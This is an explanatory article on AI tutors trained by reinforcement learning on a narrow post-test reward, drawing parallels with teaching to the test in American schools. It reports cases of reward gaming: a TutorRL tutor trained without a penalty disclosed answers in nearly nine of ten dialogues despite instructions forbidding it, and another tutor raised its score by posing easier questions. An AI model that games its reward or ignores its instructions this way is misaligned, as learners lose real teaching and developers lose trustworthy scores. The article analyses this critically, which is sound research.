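# Teaching to the test in AI tutors rewarded on a single follow-up problem

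## How AI tutors are rewarded and why a narrow test may mislead them

An AI tutor is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that helps a student work through a problem instead of handing over the answer. Khan Academy, Carnegie Learning, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have deployed such tutors, according to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026). General-purpose models make poor tutors at first because their developers trained them to answer questions, so a student who asks for homework help tends to get a finished solution.

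Developers can improve an AI tutor by writing the model better instructions or having it imitate transcripts of real teachers. A newer method is reinforcement learning, which the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes as now common. The model acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers don't have to specify what good teaching looks like, as long as they can measure whether the student learned. But training repeats that measurement many thousands of times, so it has to be quick, and a single question straight after the lesson is about the quickest available. The worry, known in schools as teaching to the test, is that the tutor may drill the steps for that one question and leave the student no better at the subject.

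### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, set out the loop for a mathematics tutor, TutorRL, which they rewarded for the student's success on the tutored problem, the same one that tutor and student had just discussed. One round goes like this:

1. Dialogue. The program picks a problem that the student can solve unaided only some of the time (between 1% and 60% of attempts). Two language models then talk about it. One is the tutor, which training will change. The other is the simulated student, which stays fixed throughout. The conversation stops when the tutor ends it or after 16 turns, and the program runs eight separate conversations on each problem.
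2. Post-test. After each conversation the student answers a question without further help. It answers several times over, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.
3. Reward. The basic reward is the share of correct answers, so 12 right out of 16 gives 0.75.
4. Update. The program compares the eight conversations about the same problem. It takes each one's reward, subtracts the average of the eight and divides by their spread. Everything that the tutor wrote in an above-average conversation becomes a little more likely in future, and everything it wrote in a below-average one a little less likely. The next round starts with the changed tutor.

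Some versions reward the learning gain instead of the raw share. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) divide the student's improvement by the largest improvement possible: (after − before) / (1 − before). A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible gain, which gives a score of 0.5.

The tutor receives a single reward for the whole conversation, so a good explanation in its third turn and a blatant hint in its ninth get the same credit. The update also contains no information about why the student succeeded, so a lesson that built understanding and one that drilled a procedure are judged only by the final score.

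The same loop is used outside mathematics. In the chess experiment in *StudentSim* (2026), the tutor comments on a wrong move that a real student once made, a simulated student chooses again, and values from the chess program Stockfish show how much the move has improved. Here too, the student's second try is in the same position the tutor has just commented on.

The simulated student is the weak part of this setup. Its parameters never change, so it "learns" only by having the text of the conversation available when it answers. People improve with practice along a well-known curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* reports that it is hard to make language models follow this curve when they play students. The paper also warns that without thorough checks on the simulated students, it is difficult to say whether a system built on them is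 reliable. Results from the training loop are therefore decent evidence of how a reward changes a tutor, but much weaker evidence of how that tutor would affect a child's learning.

### What a right answer can mean

Suppose the tutored problem is to find the long side of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. A student can reach the answer, 5, in very different ways.

One way is an item-specific procedure, a sequence of steps that solves this question or close copies of it but fails when the structure changes. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, found a clear example in a preparation book for the Massachusetts state tests. The book suggested memorising the most common whole-number right triangles, such as 3:4:5. A student who has done so can answer 5 when the two shorter sides are 3 and 4 without knowing the Pythagorean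 theorem, but is stuck when they are 2 and 5.

Near transfer is success on a new problem with the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. The foot of a ladder stands 2 metres from a wall and the top touches the wall 5 metres up. How long is the ladder? (√29, about 5.4 metres.)

Far transfer is success on a problem whose structure or setting differs from what the student practised. One example is using the Pythagorean theorem to find the distance between the points (1, 2) and (4, 9) on a graph. No triangle is given, so the student has to recognise a right triangle with legs of 3 and 7 before applying the theorem to get √58, or about 7.6.

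Retention is success after a delay, usually of days or weeks. Asking the same ladder question three weeks later, with no lesson in between, would test retention.

Near transfer rules out a memorised answer but not a memorised routine. Take a student who has drilled "square both numbers, add, take the root". That student gets the ladder right. Now say that the ladder is 5 metres long, with its foot 3 metres from the wall, and ask how high it reaches. The routine gives √34, about 5.8 metres, which is higher than the ladder is long. (The correct answer is 4.)

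That last question is near transfer in its setting, since it still involves a ladder and a wall, but far transfer in its structure, since a subtraction has replaced the sum. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, concede that the terms "near" and "far" are intuitive and "resist precise codification". Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, went further and described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. They concluded that a single estimate of "the" far-transfer effect is misguided.

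It seems well established that near transfer happens much more often than far transfer, and that people fail at near transfer more than one might expect. Perkins and Salomon describe experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a disguised version in which monsters pass globes to one another under equivalent rules. People who had worked on one version usually failed to notice that the other was the same puzzle, though they could use the connection once somebody pointed it out. So changing only the story of a problem can be a real test for a human student, even though the change looks trivial.

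### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known statement of the general problem in a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell applied this to schools. He thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence, but that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and also distort the teaching.

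Campbell's example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell admitted that his evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal. The test designer E. F. Lindquist, whom Koretz quotes, had already warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction".

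Goodhart's law is the more general claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in an article on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) links Campbell's version most closely to cases where somebody with other aims manipulates the measure. A regularity can also collapse when nobody is trying to corrupt it.

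An AI tutor can learn to teach to the test without anyone intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. The Texarkana contractors' defence would be literally true of the tutor, since the reward fully defines its task.

### How a test comes to be narrow

Most tests are narrow because they sample few items. Koretz gives every piece of knowledge two weights. The test weight is how strongly it affects the score. The inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw from the score, for instance that a student can do geometry. Large-scale tests are short, so plenty of knowledge that matters has a test weight of zero, and a post-test of one question samples about as little as a test can. A teacher can raise scores by moving time from untested knowledge to tested topics. The improvement on those topics may be real, but it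 is a mistake to read the total score as a measure of the whole subject.

Testing each lesson with a single question need not mislead training, as long as the tutor can't predict the question. Suppose the program drew each post-test question at random from all of school geometry after the dialogue ended. One question would be a poor measure of one lesson, but luck would average out over thousands of lessons, and only a tutor that raised students' general level would keep scoring well. Predictable questions remove this protection, and a post-test that repeats the tutored problem is completely predictable. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analyzed item-level results from mathematics and reading tests in three American states. A few curriculum standards supplied a large share of the points year after year, while others never appeared, and students did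 better on the standards that had been tested often. This suggests that teachers focused on what was likely to be tested, though the evidence comes from students' answers rather than observation of lessons.

Even a long, varied, unpredictable test can mislead if it is given too soon. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve "learning" for lasting changes that support retention and transfer, and call what an observer can measure during or just after practice "performance". Repeating the same thing in one sitting usually helps performance that day, while spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. An immediate test can therefore rank a lesson that produces less lasting learning above one that produces more.

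The same review also describes evidence in favor of drill. In an experiment from 1929, one group studied lists of words until they could recall every word, and another group studied for twice as many rounds. The second group remembered more on a test up to 28 days later. Both groups would presumably have had perfect scores on a test at the end of the session, so an immediate test can hide a benefit of drill as well as exaggerate one. A retention check also needs a student who can forget, so it would not work on a fixed language model with the transcript in its context.

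### Ten minutes of drill or explanation

The choice of test can affect how a tutor teaches. In an invented example, a tutor has ten minutes with a student. Each minute of drill adds 8 points to the student's score on the tested item and 1 point to the score on other items, while each minute of explanation adds 5 points to both scores.

| Ten minutes of | Tested item | Other items | Equal average |
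|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Explanation | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Switching from explanation to drill raises the score on the tested item from 50 to 80 but lowers the equal average of both kinds of item from 50 to 45. Drill therefore earns more reward than explanation if the reward is the tested-item score alone, but less if it is the average. School researchers use the term "score inflation" for a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in knowledge.

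The tutor can also mix the two. Let *d* be the minutes of drill and *w* the weight of the tested item in the reward. The tested item then gains 50 + 3*d* points and the other items gain 50 − 4*d*, so that

reward = *w*(50 + 3*d*) + (1 − *w*)(50 − 4*d*) = 50 + (7*w* − 4)*d*.

More drill raises the reward only if 7*w* is greater than 4, meaning the tested item carries more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%. Because the formula is linear in *d*, the best lesson is all drill above that point and all explanation below it. At a weight of 60%, the tutor still earns the most reward by drilling for all ten minutes, as it would at 100%. Adding broader questions to the reward may therefore not change the lesson until they carry enough weight. If each extra minute helped less than the one before, which is more realistic, the switch would be gradual. The weight can also stand for a probability. A tutor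 that faces one unknown question should drill its best guess only if the guess has more than a 4/7 chance of being right.

Economists know this trade-off from employment, where paying for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, and Koretz draws the parallel with test-based accountability. But the result assumes that drill is the faster way to a right answer on the tested item. If explanation had added 9 points a minute to both kinds of item, the narrow reward would have favored explanation too and done no harm. Which case is more common can't be determined from the arithmetic. Drill also may not be the fastest route, since a simulated student that can still read the whole conversation will do very well if the tutor just states the answer.

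An experiment is needed to find out whether students taught by a tutor trained on a narrow reward do worse on unseen or later questions than students taught by a tutor trained on a broader one. Ideally, the two tutors would start from the same model, teach similar students for the same time and differ only in the reward. The students then need to be tested on questions that neither tutor practised with them, some of them after a delay. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call a delayed test of transfer the true measure of learning, but leave it to future work.

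## TutorRL: rewarding success on the tutored problem

TutorRL's post-test gives the simulated student the tutored problem again. The student receives the whole transcript, including the answer if the tutor gave it, and an instruction to write out a complete solution.

### The solve rate and the penalty

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call their basic measure the solve rate. The student writes *K* separate solutions (eight during training), and a program compares the final number in each one, *ŝ*ₖ, with the known answer *s*:

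solve rate = (1/*K*) Σₖ 1[*ŝ*ₖ = *s*].

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every problem has a single numerical answer, so the program never has to read the student's working.

A tutor trained on this alone would probably give answers away, so the reward also includes a penalty. Another language model, acting as a judge, reads the conversation under two sets of instructions. One asks whether the tutor revealed the answer or too many of the key steps. The other asks whether the tutor's messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge gives two verdicts under each set, and a single rejection costs the tutor a fixed amount, λ:

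reward = solve rate + (*a* − 1)λ,

where *a* is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 if any is not. (There are also some bonuses and deductions for formatting and length.)

Suppose all eight solutions are right if the tutor states the answer, and four are right if it asks guiding questions. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns 1 and guiding earns 0.5. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns only 0.25, so guiding earns more. When λ is above 1, any conversation the judge accepts earns more than any it rejects, because solve rates can't differ by more than 1.

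When the judge accepts two conversations, the penalty does not distinguish between them, so the solve rate on the tutored problem still determines which one training makes more likely. A larger λ discourages some ways of reaching the right answer, but the solve rate still covers only the tutored problem.

### Results with and without the penalty

The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the student. A larger Qwen model was the judge. The problems came from BigMath, a public math collection, with 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. On average, the student could solve 25% of them unaided, and the tutor could solve 66% before training.

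| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

For these results, Google's Gemma 3, a model from another family, judged whether the tutor had given away the solution. The teaching-quality score came from a separate model that rates tutors' replies and was not used in the reward.

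The tutor was trained on the student's solve rate, with no penalty for revealing the answer. It revealed the answer in nearly nine out of ten conversations, even though its written instructions forbade it to do so at any point. The student's solve rate still reached only about 60%, probably because the tutor couldn't solve a third of the problems itself and so often gave wrong answers.

For the tutor with λ = 1.5, giveaways can explain at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points, even if every one of them took the student from no correct solutions to eight out of eight. The other 15.8 points, at least, must have come from conversations in which Gemma found no giveaway. If Gemma's classifications are roughly right, a tutor can learn from this reward to do something other than dictate answers. However, the tutor with λ = 1 gave away the solution more often (18.4%) than the one with λ = 0.75, so the effect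 of λ isn't smooth, and small differences between neighbouring settings probably mean little.

The 500 test problems were new to the tutor. In each test conversation, the tutor and student worked through one of these problems, and the student then answered the same problem again. The results are good evidence that the tutor's skill carries over to problems outside its training, but they don't show whether the student's skill carries over to other problems.

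### Three routes to the same number

In one of the BigMath problems, a student means to press the *x*² key on a calculator but presses the √*x* key by mistake and gets 9. The task is to find the answer the student should have gotten. The student must have entered 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561.

After a conversation about this problem, one student might write 6,561 because the tutor stated it. Another might have learned only to square the number on the display and then square the result. A third might have understood that squaring undoes a square root and so recovers the number entered, and that pressing the intended key then gives the answer. Two more questions would distinguish these three students.

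| What the student took away | √*x* pressed for *x*², display shows 9 | √*x* pressed for *x*², display shows 5 | *x*² pressed for √*x*, display shows 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied answer | 6,561 (right) | nothing to copy | nothing to copy |
| The procedure | 6,561 (right) | 625 (right) | 65,536 (wrong) |
| Understanding | 6,561 (right) | 625 (right) | 2 (right) |

TutorRL's post-test consists of the first column, where all three students have a solve rate of 1. The judge can detect the copied answer if the tutor stated it outright, but it is much less likely to detect the procedure, because a tutor can draw that out through questions ("What is 9 squared? And what is 81 squared?") while the student does most of the talking. If the judge accepts both a drilled lesson and an explained one, one extra correct solution after the drilled lesson is enough for training to favour it.

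A copied answer would be wrong if the problem's numbers changed. In 2026, Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL on unseen variants with the tutor's words hidden, and it did no better than the model it started from.

"Understanding" is also too strong a word for a simulated student that has only the text of the conversation to draw on. That text may contain a general principle or a list of steps for this one problem, and either can be enough for the student to reach the numerical answer.

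Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues claim in their introduction that their rewards "mirror authentic long-term learning outcomes". This seems too strong, because the test immediately follows the tutoring and repeats the same problem. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they note that nobody has validated the approach with real students. They also suggest that under a very heavy penalty the student might solve fewer problems but actually learn how to solve them. That may be true, but their measurements could not confirm it.

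### Rewarding the next reply

Other developers have used even narrower signals. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) score the tutor one message at a time. At a given point in a recorded conversation, they collect four candidates for the tutor's next message, one from a human tutor and three from language models. For each candidate, a statistical model of the student predicts how likely the student's next reply is to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o also grades each candidate against a list of good teaching practices, such as pinpointing the error and withholding the final answer. They average the two results to score each message, then train the tutor on pairs of messages to make it more likely to write the higher-scoring one.

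The predicted chance of a correct reply rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors, while the grade for teaching practice stayed level with GPT-4o's. But the model that made these predictions also supplied the training scores, so the gain shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise, but doesn't show that students would answer correctly. Two university students also compared the messages at 50 points in the conversations and on average ranked the trained tutor's highest for likely success, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement).

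How the tutor raised its score matters more here than the size of the increase. In TutorRL the post-test is fixed, so the tutor can't make it easier. In this design the tutor writes the question that the student answers next. In one conversation, the student has to find Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 per half dozen. The student has confused income with profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, which gave a predicted chance of a correct answer of 0.59. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance to 0.84.

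Scarlatos and colleagues report that the tutor raised predicted correctness mainly by posing more manageable tasks. They regard this as a strength, reasonably, since good human tutors also break a problem into steps. They add that most of the tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic. In one, the student had to work out how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB a minute, which involves seeing how the two quantities are related. Still, when a student correctly halves 50, that shows only that they can do that step. The predictor gives no credit for returning to the profit later or for a student who can set up the next such problem alone. The grade for teaching practice presumably limits how trivial the questions become, because it includes whether a message helps the student move forward.

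The authors define the outcome as a correct next reply and don't claim transfer, although their title includes the words "learning outcomes". They name the lack of real students as their most significant limitation and leave concept mastery and performance on post-dialogue assessments to future work.

Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, train a tutor to look further ahead, but only to the end of the conversation. The tutor receives a reward of +1 if the simulated student solves the target problem within 20 turns and −1 if not, with earlier successes worth more. With a discount of 10% a turn, for example, a solution in the third turn would be worth 0.73 and one in the tenth 0.35. At each turn the tutor chooses whether to instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question. It learned how to make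 this choice from 3,000 simulated conversations about a single problem on average speed. A correct answer ends the session, so the tutor gains nothing by checking whether the student can solve another problem.

### A second try at a chess move

The chess experiment in *StudentSim* can grade the student's second try more finely than right or wrong, because Stockfish values positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The basic reward is tanh(*d*/500), where *d* is the improvement from the student's original move to the second try, capped at 1,500 centipawns either way. An improvement of one pawn earns 0.20, five pawns earn 0.76 and fifteen earn almost 1, so correcting one enormous blunder can't outweigh everything else. An illegal move earns −1.

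On its own, this term favours telling players the move. The researchers had found that their simulated players switched to the best move 99.6% of the time when the tutor diagnosed the mistake and explained the correction, which usually involves naming the move, and 76% of the time when it only asked leading questions. The full reward counteracts this by multiplying the basic reward by two factors. One shrinks it by as much as 86% if the explanation doesn't look like Socratic questioning. The other shrinks it if the explanation misdescribes the board, for instance by mentioning a piece that isn't there.

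Eight competitive chess players then rated the advice of three tutors without knowing which was which. The tutor trained on the full reward avoided misleading factual errors in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor before reinforcement learning. Its guidance score rose from 2.99 to 3.31 out of 5, and its score for suiting a student who likes Socratic questions rose from 2.80 to 3.93. The third tutor was trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 playing the student and was rewarded only for how much the student's move improved. Its guidance score improved slightly, to 3.08, but it became worse on the other two measures, avoiding misleading errors in 71.6% of its responses and scoring 2.42 for suiting the student.

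The researchers take the results as evidence that a faithful simulated student is a useful source of reward. The comparison can't show how much the second move contributed, because the winning tutor had both a different simulated student and the two extra factors. Its biggest gains were in accuracy about the board and in Socratic style, which are what those factors reward.

The ratings also cover only the advice, not its effect. No player read the advice and then played on, and neither the reward nor the ratings involved a new position that called for the same idea. *StudentSim* presents the experiment as a proof of concept and leaves measuring students' improvement over time to a later study with real users.

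### Why use such a reward

These rewards have strong practical advantages. A program can compare a number with an answer key or look up a chess move thousands of times a day, and nobody has to label conversations. A full TutorRL training run took about two days on four graphics processors and cost roughly $400.

A better argument is that these rewards depend on something the student does (or, in the work of Scarlatos and colleagues, is likely to do), whereas a judge of teaching style can give a high score to a lesson that achieves nothing. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate and trained only on the judge's verdicts, the student's improvement fell to 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model built for tutoring, had the best teaching-quality score in their comparison and almost never gave away a solution, but it raised the solve rate by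 only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it holds back too much when a student needs direct help. Another possibility is that LearnLM's teaching would help a child but is of little use to a fixed language model.

The TutorRL paper presents a conversation about the calculator problem, led by the tutor with λ = 0.75, as an example of guiding a student without giving away the answer. The tutor explains that the number entered must have been 9², asks the student to work that out, and then says that the correct key would have given 81. The student agrees, and the tutor congratulates them. But 81 is the number that was entered, and the right answer is 6,561. An automatic check of the student's final answer would have marked it wrong.

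A narrow reward might produce broad teaching. The tutor has to succeed on thousands of different problems, so it can't memorise a drill for each, and clear explanation may be the most reliable approach. TutorRL's original tests and the other experiments with next replies and second moves don't show whether this happens, because the student never gets a new question afterwards.

This is typical of the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* classified 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest evidence in each. Ten measured learning in people, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

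## American school tests: gains that did not carry over to other tests

Few studies of AI tutoring give students a different test afterwards, but researchers have done this in American schools since about 1990. They use an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject with no rewards or penalties attached. Scores should rise on both tests if students have learned more mathematics, but much less on the audit test if they have mainly learned how to pass the rewarded one.

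### One district, two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did the first empirical study of score inflation in a large, poor urban school district, which they agreed not to name. The district gave its third-graders one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched to another in 1987. Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they faced no formal rewards or penalties.

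In 1990 the researchers brought back the old test and gave it to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, so 4.3 is typical of a student three months into fourth grade. The third-graders took the district's tests in spring, when the national average was 3.7. The median school scored as follows:

| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
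| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, and then recovered, especially between the first and second years. By 1990 the district's results looked as good as in 1986, but on the old test students were four months behind the third-graders of 1986. The new test also compared students with a more recent and stronger national sample. After adjusting for that, the researchers put the old-test score at 3.7, six months below the new-test score from the same year.

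A difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain this, because the new test looked harder in 1987 and the old one looked harder in 1990. The stronger national sample explains some of the first drop, but probably only a month or two of it. The more obvious difference is which test teachers were preparing students for.

The difference between the two tests varied a lot by school. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test than on the new one, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on the old test, by about three months at most.

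The reading results are less clear. Scores never recovered on the new test, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests after the adjustment. But old-test scores had fallen by four months since 1986, perhaps because the 1986 scores were inflated or because students had become worse at reading.

Third-graders might also try less hard on a researcher's test than on the official one. To check this, the researchers gave 136 students a parallel form of the new mathematics test, with different questions built to the same design. The median score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official test, so lack of effort probably wasn't the cause. (Having practised on the official test could have hidden a small loss of effort.)

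Another group took an alternative test that covered the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These formats are harder, so the researchers used results from two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Even after this adjustment, the district's students scored seven months lower in mathematics on the alternative test and three months lower in reading, whereas new questions in the familiar style had shown almost no inflation.

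The researchers randomised only which extra test each school took, and they didn't assign schools to more or less pressure. So although Koretz later described the study as a cluster-randomised experiment, it is better evidence that the gap existed than that pressure caused it.

### Was it cheating?

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that the case against high-stakes testing rests on very little evidence. Phelps fairly criticizes the 1991 study for never getting past preliminary findings from one district, and for being impossible to repeat because the district and the tests are anonymous.

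Phelps also questions whether two commercial tests should agree, since states differ over what third-graders should learn and lessons change over four years. A change in lessons could explain some of the fall on the old test between 1986 and 1990, but it poorly explains the seven-month gap on the alternative test, which the researchers designed to match both the new test and the district's curriculum.

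Phelps blames lax security. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Researchers named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where "all the children are above average". Schools often ran the tests themselves, so staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time or use the same form year after year. Most of these tests had no formal consequences, and Phelps concludes that high-stakes tests are more trustworthy because officials guard them more carefully.

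Phelps's data give this explanation little support. He measured inflation as how many points a state's scores were above the national midpoint, minus the state's lead on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of students in each state takes. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in those with tight security. But after he accounted for stakes, general achievement and how often states changed their questions, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation. That result was very uncertain (p = 0.61, when researchers usually want less than 0.05), and he had complete data for only 20 states.

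High stakes were associated with less inflation in the same analysis, though this result was also uncertain (p = 0.09). Low general achievement was the strongest predictor of inflation, but part of that link comes from the method, because Phelps subtracted NAEP scores to calculate inflation and then used NAEP scores to predict it. He concedes that the analysis is a poor test of the security explanation, since a state might have described its security for one test and reported scores from another.

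Cheating is also a poor explanation for the 1991 district's scores. If students had seen the official questions beforehand, they should have done worse on the parallel form, but they scored the same on both. Phelps finds this suspicious, because students normally try harder on a test that counts. However, the pressure in this district was on teachers, and eight-year-olds may not have known or cared which test mattered.

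### State tests and the national assessment

NAEP is a useful audit test because it doesn't report results for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools based on their results on a new state test. The legislature required the test to follow the frameworks that set out what NAEP covers. This largely answers the objection that the two tests may measure different things.

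According to Koretz, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores had risen after two years by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP. A real gain of that size would move an average student to about the 77th percentile. In mathematics, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that gains over three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, in both fourth and eighth grade. Most of Kentucky's questions required students to write an answer or carry out a task, so getting rid of multiple choice didn't prevent this gap.

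Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve in reading, scoring significantly higher on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Schools had excluded some students with disabilities from the 1998 test, which cast doubt on the gain. A researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

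More recent gaps are much smaller. The latest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), examined two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. On average, scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.014 on NAEP, so about three-quarters of the small state gain did not appear on NAEP. The researchers note that score inflation could produce this gap, but so could schools teaching the content of the state test, which differs slightly from NAEP's.

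Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warned that a simple comparison of two tests is useful only when the gap is very large, because even real learning won't carry over completely to a test with a somewhat different purpose. The gap in Kentucky's early reading results is large enough to be convincing, but a gap of about 0.05 could easily have a cause other than teaching to the test.

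There is also good evidence that pressure can produce real learning. The No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, extended test-based accountability to the whole country. States had to set rising targets for the share of students proficient in reading and mathematics, ending at 100% in 2014 (Ho and Polikoff, 2025, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*). Schools that kept missing the targets faced penalties that began with a public label and could end in closure.

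In a 2011 article, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used NAEP scores to estimate the law's effect. They compared states that already held schools accountable for test scores, where the law changed less, with states that did not. They found that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation by 2007. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, mainly among lower-achieving students, but they found no improvement in reading. Their method assumes that nothing else affected the two groups of states differently at about the same time.

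Gains on NAEP are hard to dismiss as teaching to the test, because schools did not have to pass NAEP. But scores on the state's own test may still be inflated. If a state's own scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations and its NAEP scores by 0.2, its students have probably learned something, but the state scores probably overstate how much. A narrow reward can both produce real learning and overstate it, so evidence of real learning doesn't show that the reward measures learning accurately.

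### How teachers raise scores

Koretz describes several ways teachers respond to pressure. They may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, all of which should help students learn. They may also cheat. Reallocation and coaching are the responses that matter most for test design.

Reallocation means moving time and effort towards what the test rewards. For example, New York's eighth-grade curriculum required students to work out angles formed by parallel lines and to understand that the same numerical information can appear as arithmetic, as algebra or as a graph. The curriculum didn't rank the two standards, but over four years the state test included the first standard six times and the second not at all.

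A teacher who noticed this could spend more time on angles and less on graphs. The students would get better at angles, and only the total score would be misleading.

Coaching focuses on incidental features of the questions, such as their format or wording, and can make even the score on a single topic misleading. Another New York standard required students to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 4 × 10⁶. In four of the five questions on it, students had to pick the largest of four such numbers. Koretz explains that a teacher could coach students to pick the number with the largest exponent (the small raised figure) and, if two are tied, the one with the larger number in front.

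A student can follow this rule without knowing what an exponent is, but it wouldn't help them work out that 6 × 10⁵ is 20 times as large as 3 × 10⁴. On another set of nearly identical questions, students could find the answer by matching the words "measure" and "mass" in the question with "scale" in one of the options.

Phelps doubts that coaching achieves much. He cites a review of 21 studies of preparation courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The review found average gains of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. This is good evidence that short courses have small effects, but weaker evidence about schools, where teachers have the whole year and can drop untested topics as well as teach test-taking tricks.

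The phrase "teaching to the test" covers both bad practice and good teaching. In *Teaching to the Test*, an article for ASCD, an American educators' association, the testing specialist James Popham distinguished item-teaching, which prepares students for the actual questions or clones of them, from curriculum-teaching, which aims at the knowledge and skills that the questions represent. One of his example clones changes only the kind of fruit and the sex of the person eating it, so the student has to do exactly the same thinking. In a later article, Popham advised educators to stop using the phrase and specify which of the two they meant.

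Popham's distinction helps identify coaching but is less useful for reallocation. A teacher who covers angles thoroughly and never looks at an old question isn't item-teaching. But the total score will still mislead people if the extra time spent on angles came from topics the test leaves out.

### Why the questions are predictable

Reallocation and coaching both depend on teachers being able to guess what the test will contain. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz studied this in New York and Massachusetts mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008. Koretz reports that New York's eighth-grade tests covered 58% of the state's standards over the three years, while those in Massachusetts covered 90%. Broad coverage gives only partial protection, because a few standards can still account for many of the points. In the Massachusetts tenth-grade test, one standard consistently accounted for at least 15% of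 the points.

The questions within a standard can be predictable too. Over five years, New York's tests included 12 questions about applying percentages to things like tax and sale prices. Eleven gave a starting amount and a percentage, and asked for either that percentage of the amount or the new total. Only one asked for a percentage change. A student could therefore do well by learning two routines, even though the standard covers more.

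Jennings and Bearak found that students did better on standards that were tested often. This could reflect either a harmful shift of teaching time or a sensible focus on important material, since a standard may be tested often because it matters.

Tests are predictable for practical reasons. Adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, and teachers and parents may protest if a high-stakes test contains surprises. Testing agencies also want similar questions so they can compare one year's results with the next. To do this, they usually repeat a small set of secret questions. If students do better on these, the agency concludes that students know more and adjusts the scale accordingly.

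Coaching can undermine this method even if nobody leaks the secret questions. The secret questions resemble the public ones, so students who have learned tricks for the public questions will do better on both, and the agency will count the improvement as learning. An AI developer who generates post-test questions from a fixed template could make the same mistake, because a tutor can learn to teach the template.

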